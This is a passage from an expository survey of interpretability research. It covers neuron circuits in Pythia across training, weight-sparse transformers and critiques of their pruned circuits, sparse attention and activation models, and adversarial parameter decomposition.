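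The circuit failed when an adverb came before the verb. Sufficiency fell to 42% on sentences such as "The guard near the doctors often". The later neurons may work only directly after a noun. If so, the model must use other neurons after an adverb, and a circuit for agreement in general would need more than 18.

### The circuit shrinks during training

Pythia is available in copies saved at many stages of its training, so Yao and colleagues could look for the circuit at each stage. They ranked the neurons at the subject and estimated how many of the top-ranked ones were needed to reach 50% on both necessity and sufficiency. They also scored each head by the lower of the two measures. Head 13.7 in the table belongs to the final circuit.

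| Training step | Neurons needed at the subject | Head 15.7 | Head 13.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 555 | 49.4% | under 4% |
| 5,000 | 83 | 51.2% | 11.5% |
| 8,000 | 42 | 42.8% | 21.6% |
| 18,000 | 21 | 24.5% | 41.1% |
| 50,000 | 41 | 8.5% | 54.9% |
| 143,000 (end) | 31 | 3.9% | 67.1% |

At step 2,000, the model already chose the right verb for both members of 99.0% of the pairs, compared with 94.8% at the end, but its mechanism needed about 18 times as many neurons as the final one. A circuit's size therefore depends on how far training has gone, not only on how difficult the task is. Most of the neurons that remain were also needed earlier in training. All 21 neurons needed at step 18,000 were among the 42 needed at step 8,000, and 18 of them were still in the final set.

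Ten training runs of the smaller Pythia-410M with different random seeds all needed between 345 and 766 neurons at step 2,000. By the end of training, eight of them needed between 6 and 58, although in two of these the number had risen from an earlier low. The other two runs had sudden setbacks in training. In one, the number rose from 35 at step 50,000 to 255 at the end, and only one of the 35 neurons was among the 255.

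The decline is also less regular under a stricter standard. When Yao and colleagues required 70% instead of 50%, the number for Pythia-1B rose again at the last checkpoint. They think this is because the final model relies more on neurons just before the verb, which a count at the subject leaves out.

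## Models trained with few nonzero weights

The circuits described so far come from ordinary dense models, in which nearly every weight is nonzero. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead trained small transformers with as few as 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero, then pruned them to isolate the circuits for simple programming tasks. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models that predict text equally well, and a few are simple enough to explain connection by connection. A later replication confirmed most of the size advantage but also showed that this kind of pruning can produce small circuits that work differently from the model they came from.

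### Keeping only the largest weights

Gao and colleagues wanted to reduce the mixing of concepts, the same problem that had motivated sparse autoencoders. A model has less room to mix concepts if each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates of the residual stream. They therefore expected sparse weights to push a model towards giving each concept its own neuron or coordinate.

Each training step first updates all the weights as usual. The program then keeps the entries with the largest absolute values in each matrix and sets the others to zero. If it keeps two entries of (0.9, 0.02, 0.01, −0.005), the result is (0.9, 0.02, 0, 0). A weight can return from zero because the optimiser still calculates a gradient for it. If the next update gives (0.9, 0.01, 0.03, 0), the third weight takes the place of the second. The model starts dense, and the share of nonzero weights falls to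 its target over the first half of training.

This method can make a model wider without adding nonzero weights. Most of the models have 8 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 coordinates, compared with 768 in GPT-2 small. Gao and colleagues also limited the activations so that at most about a quarter at each point in a layer are nonzero. They trained the models only on Python code generated by larger OpenAI models.

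### Pruning to a fixed loss

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens. In one, it closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark, depending on how the string began. In another, it continues a variable name with ".add" if the variable is a set and with "+=" if it is a string.

A node is much smaller than an attention head. It is one MLP neuron, one coordinate of a head's query, key or value vector, or one coordinate of the residual stream at a point where a layer reads from it or writes to it. Gao and colleagues call these coordinates channels. An edge is a single nonzero weight between two nodes, so a neuron that reads one residual channel and writes to another makes a circuit of three nodes and two edges.

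The pruning program learns a mask with one number per node. If the number is positive, the node stays. Otherwise the program replaces the node's activation with its average over the training data, at every position and on every prompt. This on-off rule has no useful slope, so gradient descent uses the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. Training minimises the task loss plus a penalty for each node kept. The program then searches for the number of nodes at which the loss just reaches 0.15. Gao and colleagues reran the whole search with 256 different settings for every combination of model and task.

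The task loss is the average of −ln p(right token), so a loss of 0.15 corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−0.15), or 86%, for the right answer. Unlike the KL divergence, this loss doesn't compare the circuit with the full model. A circuit gets a better score for a right answer even if the full model gets it wrong or reaches it by another route.

The pruned models were often badly calibrated, so Gao and colleagues fitted a scale and a shift to the final logits, which makes the target loss easier to reach. For example, if only two tokens compete and a circuit gives the right one a logit 0.5 higher than the other, its loss is 0.47. Multiplying the logits by four raises the difference to 2 and lowers the loss to 0.13, which meets the target. Gao and colleagues write that it is unclear whether this correction is principled in general.

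### Sixteen times smaller

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with about the same loss on ordinary Python code. They pruned both models on every task to a range of target losses. Averaged over tasks, the sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller than the dense model's at any given target.

Their main measure of size is the number of edges, which favours sparse models almost by definition. If a circuit in a dense model keeps ten residual channels and ten neurons that read from them, there are 100 edges between the channels and the neurons, because no weight is zero. The same 20 nodes in a sparse model might have only a dozen edges. Having fewer edges still helps a person who has to check each connection, but the number of nodes may not have fallen by a factor of 16.

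The circuits were also necessary, since performance on the task collapsed when the experimenters ablated only the circuit's nodes.

Sparser weights gave smaller circuits but made the model worse at predicting code. Widening the model while holding the number of nonzero weights fixed gave both smaller circuits and better predictions. According to Gao and colleagues, keeping circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remains a challenge, and GPT-2 small, a small model by current standards, has 124 million.

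### Closing a quotation mark

The researchers interpreted three circuits by hand, spending about a day on each. They chose ones that looked simple, and they removed some nodes that the pruning had missed.

The best-understood circuit closes strings. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) lists its parts as five residual channels, two neurons in the first MLP layer, and one query-key channel and one value channel in a later attention head. It works like this:

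1. At the token that opens the string, one neuron detects a quotation mark of either kind. It is positive for both.
2. The other neuron classifies the mark. It is positive for a double quotation mark and negative for a single one.
3. The attention head uses the detector as its key. The query at the last token is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening quotation mark and largely ignores the tokens in between.
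4. The head uses the classifier as its value. It copies the positive or negative number to the last token, where it raises the logit of the matching mark.

Gao and colleagues checked the claim that the query is constant by fixing it at one value throughout the training data. This raised the model's loss by 0.000026 nats per token, compared with 0.000147 when they set the query to zero. The constant therefore accounts for most of the query's effect on the loss.

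The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues think this suggests that a person could trace such a circuit by following the weights, without task prompts. Some of the nodes have the same meaning on all the training data, while others also respond to unrelated things.

### Counting brackets, and getting it wrong

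In another task, the model has to close a Python list with "]" if the list is flat and with "]]" if it is nested. The model does this by taking an average, rather than by counting the open brackets as a person would.

The embedding of the "[" token sets off a value channel in an early attention head, so that this channel marks open brackets. The head's query is almost zero, which means that it attends equally to every token so far. Its output is therefore roughly

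depth signal = number of open brackets ÷ number of tokens so far

A second head turns this signal into a yes-or-no decision. It uses the signal as its query, and by default it attends to a "sink", an extra term in the softmax that carries no information. Only a strong depth signal outweighs the sink, and the head then makes the model more likely to output "]]".

This account predicts two mistakes. Suppose the second head switches on when the signal exceeds 0.15. A nested list with 2 open brackets among 10 tokens gives 0.2, and a flat list with 1 gives 0.1, so the model closes both correctly. But if the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its signal falls to 0.1, and the model would wrongly close it with a single bracket. If a code comment before a flat list contains a stray "[", there may be 2 open brackets among 12 tokens. The signal is then 0.17, and the model would wrongly close the flat list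 with two brackets.

Gao and colleagues found both errors in the full, unpruned model. The errors on long lists closely followed the size of the depth signal, and dense models of similar ability made them too. This is much better evidence for the circuit than its task loss, because a circuit that just happened to give the right answers would be unlikely to predict the full model's mistakes.

The published circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but Gao and colleagues left out 11 attention channels and 48 MLP neurons that also take part. The attention channels belong to a layer that writes nearly the same depth signal a second time. The researchers removed this copy and scaled up the original to compensate. In a check on the training data, replacing the copy with a multiple of the original raised the loss by 0.0007 nats per token, while deleting it raised the loss by 0.004, so the two are mostly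 redundant. Gao and colleagues warn that using such rescaling freely can hide real complexity. The 59 omitted parts matter little for understanding the algorithm, but a count of the parts that the model uses would include them.

The third circuit tracks whether a variable named "current" is a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name onto the token that gives its value, and a later head uses the name to find that token. These two heads contribute seven query-key and value channels. The researchers claim only a partial explanation of this circuit.

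### The cost, and bridges to dense models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both for training and for use. Graphics processors get most of their speed from multiplying solid blocks of numbers, and nonzero weights scattered through a matrix don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units that multiply blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for all its other units combined. Training also calculates gradients for the weights that are zero. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never be as efficient as dense ones, which would rule out building frontier models this way.

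A later note from the project, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, describes the need to train special models as a downside that the team accepts. In return, the team can be sure that the parts interact sparsely, because a weight of zero has no effect.

The researchers also tried to use a sparse model to study an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", one before each attention and MLP layer, that translate the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back. During training, the computation could start in one model and switch to the other through a bridge, and the result had to stay close to the dense model's output.

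To test the bridges, the experimenters gave both models code with a double-quoted string. In the sparse model, they set the one channel that encodes the type of quotation mark to its value for a single mark. They translated this change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model's probability of a single quotation mark then rose steeply. In a second test, editing a channel for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

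These results suggest that the dense model stores similar information at the same depth. They don't show that it has an equally small circuit, because one channel of the sparse model translates into a change across the dense model's whole residual stream.

### Thirty nodes for a nonsense task

The pruning program looks for any small set of nodes that does the task, so it could in principle find one that the model doesn't use. A researcher in the Anthropic Fellows Program investigated this in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*. The researcher trained four two-layer transformers on simple children's stories. Three were sparse, with between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights nonzero, and one was dense.

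The Fellow first tested whether the size advantage of sparse models would hold, counting nodes instead of edges because an edge count favours sparse models by construction. On two tasks, choosing between "he" and "she" and between "him" and "her", all three sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one at equal task loss. On the third task, choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the three did, and by a smaller margin. The comparison is rough because the models had different numbers of nonzero weights.

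The Fellow then ran the pruning program on a nonsense task. In the real pronoun task, the model continues "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" and "when mia was at the park," with "she". In the nonsense version, the right continuation is "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name. Training on children's stories should not teach a model this rule. Even so, pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes with a loss below 0.05, which means it typically gave the required word a probability above 95%. The real task needed about 10 nodes at a similar loss.

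The real task needed fewer nodes, so circuit size is still some evidence of what the model has learned. But 30 nodes would have looked like a very sparse circuit to anyone who didn't know that the other task was nonsense. Conmy and colleagues' test on scrambled weights, described above, pointed to a similar problem with mask learning, but here the model was properly trained and only the task was arbitrary.

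### Nodes that change their meaning

The circuits for real tasks also differed from the model. In one pronoun circuit, the attention head keeps value channels but no query or key channels, so it attends equally to all tokens. In the full model, the same head attends strongly from the last token to the name. The circuit works because its value channels are strong on names and close to zero on everything else, so an equal average still carries the gender of the name. According to the Fellow, the full model could not have used this shortcut. Someone who looked only at the circuit would conclude that the head doesn't need to find the name.

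Some nodes took on a new meaning after pruning. The Fellow gives three examples.

| Node | In the pruned model | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| First layer, pronoun choice ("him" or "her") | negative on female names | positive on male names |
| Attention output, pronoun choice | depends on the gender of the first name | does not depend on the first name at the last token |
| MLP output, question marks | negative on questions, about zero elsewhere | does not distinguish questions at the end of the sentence |

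A node can change in this way because its input comes from other nodes, most of which now have fixed values. A label based on a node's activations in the pruned model may therefore be accurate for that model but wrong for the one people want to understand.

### One model, two rules

The most telling experiment used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The pronoun refers to the first name. During pruning, the two names always had opposite genders, so two rules gave the right answer:

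- choose the pronoun that matches the first name;
- choose the pronoun that does not match the second name.

The rules disagree when both names have the same gender. After "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81 on such sentences, so it must mostly follow the first rule.

The Fellow ran the pruning 100 times with the same settings, changing only the random starting masks and the order of the data. In 77 runs, the circuit reached a loss below 0.15. Many of these circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero when the genders matched, so they had followed the second rule, while others behaved like the model.

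Bhaskar and colleagues also found different edges in repeated runs of Edge Pruning, but their circuits matched the model about equally well. Here the difference affects behaviour, but only on sentences outside the search data. Using KL divergence instead of task loss might have led to the same mistake, since the two rules give identical answers on every sentence in that data. Including sentences with matching genders would have solved this problem, but in general the experimenter would have to know in advance which alternative rules to exclude.

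### How ablation can create a circuit

Removing parts from a model can give it an ability it didn't have, possibly because different parts of a network often cancel each other out and pruning can remove one but leave the other. A researcher who has seen similar results with another way of dividing up a model gave this explanation in a reply to *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*.

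Imagine two nodes that affect the nonsense task. The table gives each node's effect on the logit of "when" minus the logit of "is".

| Name in the sentence | Node A | Node B | Both nodes | Node A, with B ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rita | +3 | −3 | 0 | +3 |
| Leo | −3 | +3 | 0 | −3 |

In the full model, the nodes cancel and the name does not affect the choice. With B ablated, A alone solves the nonsense task, with a loss of 0.049 if the model chooses between only the two words. Mean ablation gives the same result, because B's average over the two sentences is also zero. A model with thousands of nodes has an enormous number of such combinations, and the program searches for ones that give the required answer.

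The reply recommends letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to ablate, so that the circuit has to work even when B is restored. It also includes an untested suspicion that cancellation affects recent work on circuits of neurons.

The Fellow found that layer normalisation also makes pruned circuits look better than they should. Before the final matrix, a transformer divides the residual vector by a measure of its size. Removing most nodes makes this vector smaller, so the division enlarges whatever remains.

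Suppose the full model's vector has a size of 5 and a signal of 10 in the direction of the right answer. Normalisation divides the signal by the size, which gives 2. If a circuit contributes only a tenth of the signal, but the size of the vector also falls to a tenth, the result is 1 ÷ 0.5, which is again 2. The circuit seems to reproduce the whole effect, although it contributes only a tenth of the signal before normalisation.

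To prevent this, the Fellow saved the divisors from the full model and used them in the pruned one. In the example, the signal would then be 1 ÷ 5 = 0.2. As expected, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss, but the correction did not reliably make them behave like the full model. In the pronoun experiment with two names, it improved the results on matching genders for a model with a residual stream of 3,072 coordinates and made them worse for one with 1,024. The Fellow had tuned the pruning settings once for each model and task, then reused them for all 100 runs, so the difference between the two models may partly come from luck in the choice of settings.

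Gao and colleagues replaced ablated nodes with their averages. The Fellow used zeros instead because they usually gave much smaller circuits, even though averages supply some information and so might be expected to reduce the number of nodes a circuit needs. Layer normalisation is a likely reason, though the Fellow did not test this directly. Zeros leave the residual stream nearly empty, so normalisation can enlarge a weak signal more than it can when thousands of averages add up to a sizeable vector.

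The Fellow later thought that mean ablation might have given more faithful circuits, though it would have taken about 100 nodes for choosing "he" or "she". In another reply, a commenter reported that zero ablation had generally given larger circuits in their own experiments. Nobody seems to have explained the disagreement.

### What remains of the original result

The Fellow concludes that the experiments show the pruning method is flawed but provide little evidence about whether training with sparse weights is a good idea. A better method might still find smaller circuits in sparse models than in dense ones, and the Fellow says this is the next thing to check.

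The criticism also applies to some of Gao and colleagues' results more than others. Their models were deeper and trained on code, and they used mean ablation. They used the bracket circuit to predict mistakes and confirmed that the full model made them, which would probably not have worked if the circuit had the wrong rule. The criticism applies more strongly to the figure of 16, which depends on automatic pruning across 20 tasks, because nobody interpreted most of those circuits by hand.

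Gao and colleagues had themselves written that mean ablation is not a perfect test. Causal scrubbing, a stricter test, replaces each supposedly irrelevant node's value with values it takes on other text, instead of a single average. It also requires that two values with the same supposed meaning be interchangeable. The circuits Gao and colleagues found do not fully pass either part, and in early experiments the first part was much harder to satisfy than mean ablation.

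They argued that this does little harm, because unnatural activations should hurt a circuit's performance much more often than they help it. That seems right for ablations that an experimenter picks without looking at the result. But a pruning program picks the set of nodes whose removal gives the lowest loss, so it will find the cases where ablation helps, even if they are rare.

Gao and colleagues have a good reason to ablate with averages rather than counterfactual prompts. In the task about sets and strings, both prompts of a pair use the same variable name. Counterfactual ablation would leave the name in place everywhere, so the search would miss the part of the circuit that copies it. Their early experiments with counterfactual ablation gave good scores but unsatisfying circuits.

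*The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a more recent study, examines single weights over the whole training distribution, without pruning. A language model writes a short description of when a given weight matters, and an automatic test checks the description on new text. The descriptions passed for 17% to 35% of the nonzero weights in two sparse models, compared with 5% to 9% in two dense models. This supports the claim that sparse training makes a model easier to read, and it doesn't rely on any circuit. However, most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no verified description.

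### Sparse attention added after training

Training from scratch is the main expense, so another approach is to make an existing model sparser. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) did this for attention, without changing the number of nonzero weights, in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*. They gave each head a gate for every pair of tokens, which opens with a probability that depends on the query and the key. If the gate stays closed, that head passes no information between the two tokens.

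Further training then minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the model's prediction loss below a limit. For GPT-2, the loss started at 3.48 and the limit was 3.50. The sparse version used 0.22% of the token pairs. On a text of 64 tokens, this is between five and nine pairs per head, depending on whether the total includes pairs in which a token would attend to a later one. The method also worked on OLMo-7B, a model with 7 billion weights, which kept 0.44% of its pairs while its loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29.

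Draye and colleagues then looked for circuits of whole attention heads. In one test, GPT-2 read a string of letters, read most of it again and had to supply the last letter. They ranked the heads by how much replacing each one alone changed the logit difference, then added heads in rank order until they accounted for 90% of it. The sparse model needed 9 of its 144 heads, and the original needed 61. Most of the 9 heads showed a clean copying pattern, in which each token attends to one earlier token at a fixed distance.

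The ratio of almost seven comes from a single prompt and is higher than on the other tasks. For the indirect-object task, the greater-than task and two longer tasks on OLMo, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer edges. For each model, Draye and colleagues tried both zero and mean ablation and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit.

The lower counts apply to the retrained model. Its outputs stay close to the original's, partly because training also penalised the KL divergence between them, but retraining reorganised its attention. Nine heads are therefore enough for a model that behaves much like GPT-2, though GPT-2 itself may use many more.

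### Sparse activations instead of sparse weights

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) presents a small five-layer model, trained on short children's stories, for testing interpretability methods. Its weights are dense, but only the 8 strongest of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active at any token.

The researchers looked for the neurons behind single predictions. For example, the model gives "eat" a 98% probability of following "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". They ranked neurons by their effect on this probability and built up the circuit step by step, setting all other MLP neurons to zero. Faithfulness here is the circuit's probability for the word divided by the full model's. Completeness is the probability without the circuit divided by the full model's. Neither measure subtracts the score of a fully ablated model.

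For 15 of the 16 prompts, the circuit reached a faithfulness of at least 0.95 within the limit of 50 neurons. These circuits needed a median of 12 neurons, and 11 were enough for "eat". Completeness scores varied far more, as five of the prompts show.

| Predicted word | Neurons needed | Faithfulness | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| mirror | 3 | 0.96 | 0.91 |
| eat | 11 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| treasure | 12 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
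| table | 19 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| door | 49 | 0.95 | 0.02 |

The smallest circuit, with three neurons, is the least complete. These neurons alone give "mirror" almost as high a probability as the whole model does, but without them the model still gives the word 91% of its original probability. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to other pathways that support the same word.

Zero ablation is less artificial in this model than in most others, because nearly all its neurons are at zero anyway. This also makes the circuits look sparser than they are. The circuit's 11 neurons are 0.03% of the model's 40,960 MLP neurons. But only 40 neurons can be active at any one token, so a prompt of about ten tokens involves at most 400 or so. The circuit therefore keeps nearly 3% of the neurons that could have contributed to "eat". Each circuit also has to work for only one prompt, whereas the masks of Gao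 and colleagues have to work for every prompt in a task.

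## Components in weight space, and ablation chosen by an adversary

As the nonsense task showed, a program that picks which parts to remove can find removals that give a model an ability it never had. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, guard against this with a second program, the adversary, which looks for the most damaging ablations that a good circuit must survive. They also split the weights into new pieces that add up to the original model, and count how few of these the model needs on each input. A small language model needed about 205 pieces per token, out of roughly 10,000 in use. Single predictions needed about 150, but in one case the count was only six when the search left out the adversary.

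### Pieces that add up to the model

Four of the eight authors work at Goodfire, an interpretability research company. The method is the third version of an idea from 2025. The first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, used pieces that each took as much memory as the whole model. The second, stochastic parameter decomposition, split each weight matrix separately into much smaller pieces and tested them with random ablations. Researchers had tried it on toy models and on a single layer of GPT-2 small. The third, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds worst-case ablations, and Bushnaq and colleagues applied it to every layer of a language model.

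The method has four aims:

- The pieces add up to the original weights.
- As few pieces as possible matter on any one input.
- The output stays the same when any combination of the other pieces is missing, wholly or partly.
- Each piece is simple.

The third aim is the main difference from the circuits described so far, which only have to work when everything else in the model is ablated at once.

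Each piece, or subcomponent, reads one direction r_c from the input of a matrix and writes one direction w_c to its output:

W x = Σ_c (r_c · x) w_c + R x

R is what the subcomponents don't reproduce. Subcomponents have the same form as singular directions, but they don't have to be perpendicular and can outnumber the rows and columns of the matrix. Training could therefore in principle separate two overlapping computations that singular value decomposition would mix.

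### Which pieces does an input need?

A separate neural network reads the model's activations and predicts an importance g between 0 and 1 for each subcomponent at each token. The importance sets a lower limit on the subcomponent's mask:

m = g + (1 − g) r, where r can be anything from 0 to 1

If g is 1, the subcomponent always stays in full. If g is 0.2, its mask can be anywhere between 0.2 and 1. The remainder R always has an importance of 0, so the model should work with or without it.

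An ordinary circuit test corresponds to setting r to 0 for every part, which removes all the unimportant parts at once. VPD has to work for every combination of r values. There are far too many combinations to try, so training uses random values and values chosen by an adversary.

Bushnaq and colleagues remove weights, so they point out that they don't need to choose a replacement activation. But removing a subcomponent sets its contribution to zero, so constant contributions count as necessary, as they do under zero ablation. For example, one subcomponent in the last attention layer seems to do little except keep activations at their usual size, yet removing it destroyed a prediction that the other outputs of that layer hardly affected.

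### Two pieces that cancel

Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and the correct token's logit is 1 higher than the other's. Subcomponent A raises this difference by 4 and subcomponent B lowers it by 4, so their effects cancel. The table shows what happens under different masks.

| Mask of A | Mask of B | Logit difference | Probability of the right token | KL from the full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
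| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| 0 | 1 | −3 | 0.05 | 1.66 |

Removing both subcomponents changes nothing, so a search that tests only this case would leave both out of the circuit. Random masks, as in the third row, usually reveal some of the problem but rarely come close to the worst case. An adversary that follows the gradient moves towards the worst case, shown in the last row. Bushnaq and colleagues' criterion then counts both subcomponents as important, so the circuit grows by two.

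The stricter test also rules out a decomposition that would otherwise look ideal. A decomposition could have one piece for each text in the training data, designed to give the model's exact output on that text when all other pieces are removed, plus a last piece that makes the sum equal the original weights. Each text would then need only one piece for a perfect match, but the pieces would be a lookup table with no connection to how the model works. Restoring some of the other pieces would expose this, because each would add its own unrelated output.

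This matters because the network that predicts importance is much larger than the language model. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many. It also receives the whole text, including the tokens that the model still has to predict, so its choice of subcomponents could carry information about the answer. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, if training used only the predicted importances as masks, it could easily reach an almost perfect match without capturing more of the model's computation.

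### Five terms in one loss

Training adjusts the subcomponents and the importance network together to minimise a weighted sum of five terms.

1. **Adversarial error.** This is the KL divergence between the full model and the model with worst-case masks. The adversary raises the divergence by gradient ascent, taking three steps per batch and keeping its values of r for the next batch.
2. **Random error.** This is the same divergence with random values of r, applied to a random selection of the matrices.
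3. **Importance.** This is the sum of g^p over all subcomponents, averaged over tokens. The exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training. At 0.4, an importance of 0.01 still costs 16% as much as an importance of 1, so small values tend to go to zero.
4. **Frequency.** This makes a subcomponent more expensive per use if it matters on many tokens.
5. **Remainder.** This is the average squared size of the entries in R.

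The frequency term is included because even a rank-one subcomponent can combine two unrelated jobs. Suppose one subcomponent matters on eight tokens of a batch, four for each job. Splitting it into two subcomponents that matter on four tokens each leaves the third term unchanged, because 4 + 4 = 8. The frequency term multiplies each subcomponent's token count by log₂(1 + count), so the total falls from 25.4 to 18.6 and training favours the split.

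The number of subcomponents therefore depends partly on this preference. Bushnaq and colleagues say that they are not confident it is the best choice, and that nobody has a general measure of how simple a subcomponent is.

### 205 subcomponents per token

The researchers trained a four-layer transformer on a large collection of ordinary text and code. It has 67 million weights. About 28 million are in the 24 attention and MLP matrices that they decomposed, and the rest are in the matrix that turns tokens into vectors and the final vectors into logits.

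| What the figure counts | Number |
|---|---|
| Subcomponents available for training | 38,912 |
| In use (average importance above one in a million) | 9,972 |
| Needed per token, on average | 205 |

The 205 subcomponents are 2.1% of those in use and 0.5% of those available. The 0.5% means little, because the experimenters choose how many to make available. When they repeated the training with between half and four times as many available, the number in use (defined slightly differently) stayed at roughly 6,500 to 7,000, and sparsity and fidelity hardly changed. For comparison, the 24 matrices have up to 18,432 singular directions in total (768 each), and 205 is 1.1% of that.

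The subcomponents in use can't add up to all the weights. The query matrix of layer 1 (counting from zero) has only 15 in use, while a matrix of its size generally needs 768 rank-one pieces. The rest of the matrix must be in the remainder or in subcomponents that almost never matter. On this account, most of what that matrix could do makes almost no difference to the model's predictions on ordinary text.

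The 205 includes every subcomponent with an importance above zero. A cutoff of 0.1 would give a smaller count with almost no loss of fidelity, judging by the scores below. The average count also differs widely between layers, with 92 of the 205 in the last layer and only 19 in layer 1.

### What the pieces do

A subcomponent can span several attention heads, so a behaviour that involves many heads may need few subcomponents. In layer 1, one head gives about 60% of its attention to the previous token, and several others also favour recent tokens. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent seem to produce this pattern across the heads. Ablating the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all the heads that had attended to them strongly, while ablating other query subcomponents had little effect. A circuit made of heads would need most of the layer to cover this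 behaviour. The two subcomponents determine only which tokens the heads attend to, and other subcomponents carry the information.

A subcomponent can also respond strongly to a token without being important there. Another query subcomponent in the same layer responds to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it is usually important only when the verb follows a word such as "it", "there" or "here", because only those words have matching key subcomponents. After "she", its response has little effect on where the heads attend. The count of 205 excludes such responses.

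To test how separate the subcomponents are, Bushnaq and colleagues edited one that is active at the start of emoticons so that it would write the token "o", making the faces look surprised. The edit worked, but it also affected some other text. Training a small adjustment to the same matrix on 947 examples gave better results with fewer side effects. The researchers acknowledge that they picked this case because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents used only for emoticons.

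### How closely the pieces match the model

The next table gives the average loss on text the model did not see in training. Every row except the first leaves out the remainder. The last column shows how much of its training the original model had completed when it reached the same loss.

| Masks | Loss | Share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| Every subcomponent kept | 2.72 | 82.4% |
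| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only subcomponents with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Only those above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The fourth row is the closest to an ordinary circuit test, because it keeps the 205 subcomponents and removes everything else. The loss rises by 0.23, so the typical probability of the right token falls by about a fifth. A small rise in loss can correspond to a lot of lost training, because language models improve more slowly as training goes on.

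Random masks do less damage because they leave about half of each unimportant subcomponent in place. The difference of 0.10 shows that the subcomponents labelled unimportant still contribute something when they act together.

Bushnaq and colleagues also compared VPD with transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate an MLP layer using a few active features. The two kinds of unit are hard to compare, since one feature can write to several layers while VPD needs separate subcomponents for the two matrices of an MLP. They therefore counted active units per trained module, active units per MLP output and active weights. VPD had a lower loss at the same sparsity on all three measures. This advantage disappeared when they trained and tested the methods on matching objectives, though the transcoders overfit to their particular objective and VPD did not.

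### How much robustness is enough?

An adversary can choose masks that do much more damage than random ones. In this test it started from scratch and had to use the same values of r for all 128 texts, each 512 tokens long.

| Steps taken by the adversary | KL from the full model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

If the model gave each of the 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary the same probability, the KL divergence could not exceed 10.8 nats. After 160 steps, the ablated model is therefore far worse than a uniform guess, although the adversary has only changed parts with an importance below 1. The third aim clearly does not hold for every combination of ablations.

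Complete robustness may be the wrong standard, though. Networks can store more mechanisms than they have neurons, and the mechanisms a network doesn't use on a given input still interfere slightly with the output. Suppose 100 idle mechanisms each shift a logit by 0.1 in a random direction. Together they usually shift it by about 1. An adversary that removes all the negative ones leaves about 50 positive ones, which shift it by about 5. To survive this attack, the decomposition would have to count all 100 as important, although the model makes no real use of them on this input.

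Using the same r for every text is meant to prevent this, because the interference differs from text to text. That makes the high values in the table harder to dismiss as tuning to noise. Bushnaq and colleagues do not know how much robustness is necessary, and suspect that their method could achieve substantially more. They suggest requiring, in practice, robustness to the ablations that people are likely to perform when they study or edit the model.

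### One prediction, with and without the adversary

The 205 subcomponents per token serve all the model's predictions, including those for later tokens. To find the ones used for a single prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues kept the subcomponents fixed and learned new importances. On the prompt "The princess lost her crown", for example, they required a low loss only on predicting "her" after "lost". They learned the importances with random and adversarial masks, then again with the importances themselves as masks. In the table, a subcomponent used at two token positions counts twice.

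| Prediction | Full model's probability | Size with the adversary | Size without random or adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "her" after "The princess lost" | 0.586 | 150 | 6 |
| "his" after "The prince lost" | 0.512 | 160 | 6 |
| ">" after "<u,v" | 0.547 | 158 | 14 |

The six subcomponents for "her" form two short pathways. Four carry the princess's gender to the position of "lost", and two seem to use the verb to raise the probability of a pronoun. This explanation is readable, but the probabilities for "her" under different masks suggest that it is incomplete.

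| Circuit | Importances as masks | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 subcomponents | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 subcomponents | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

An adversary can choose ablations outside the six-subcomponent circuit that reduce the probability of "her" to below 0.0005. The circuit can produce the word but can't suppress other parts of the model that favour different words. Adding random masks to the search gave a circuit of 14 subcomponents, but the adversary could still reduce the probability to below 0.0005.

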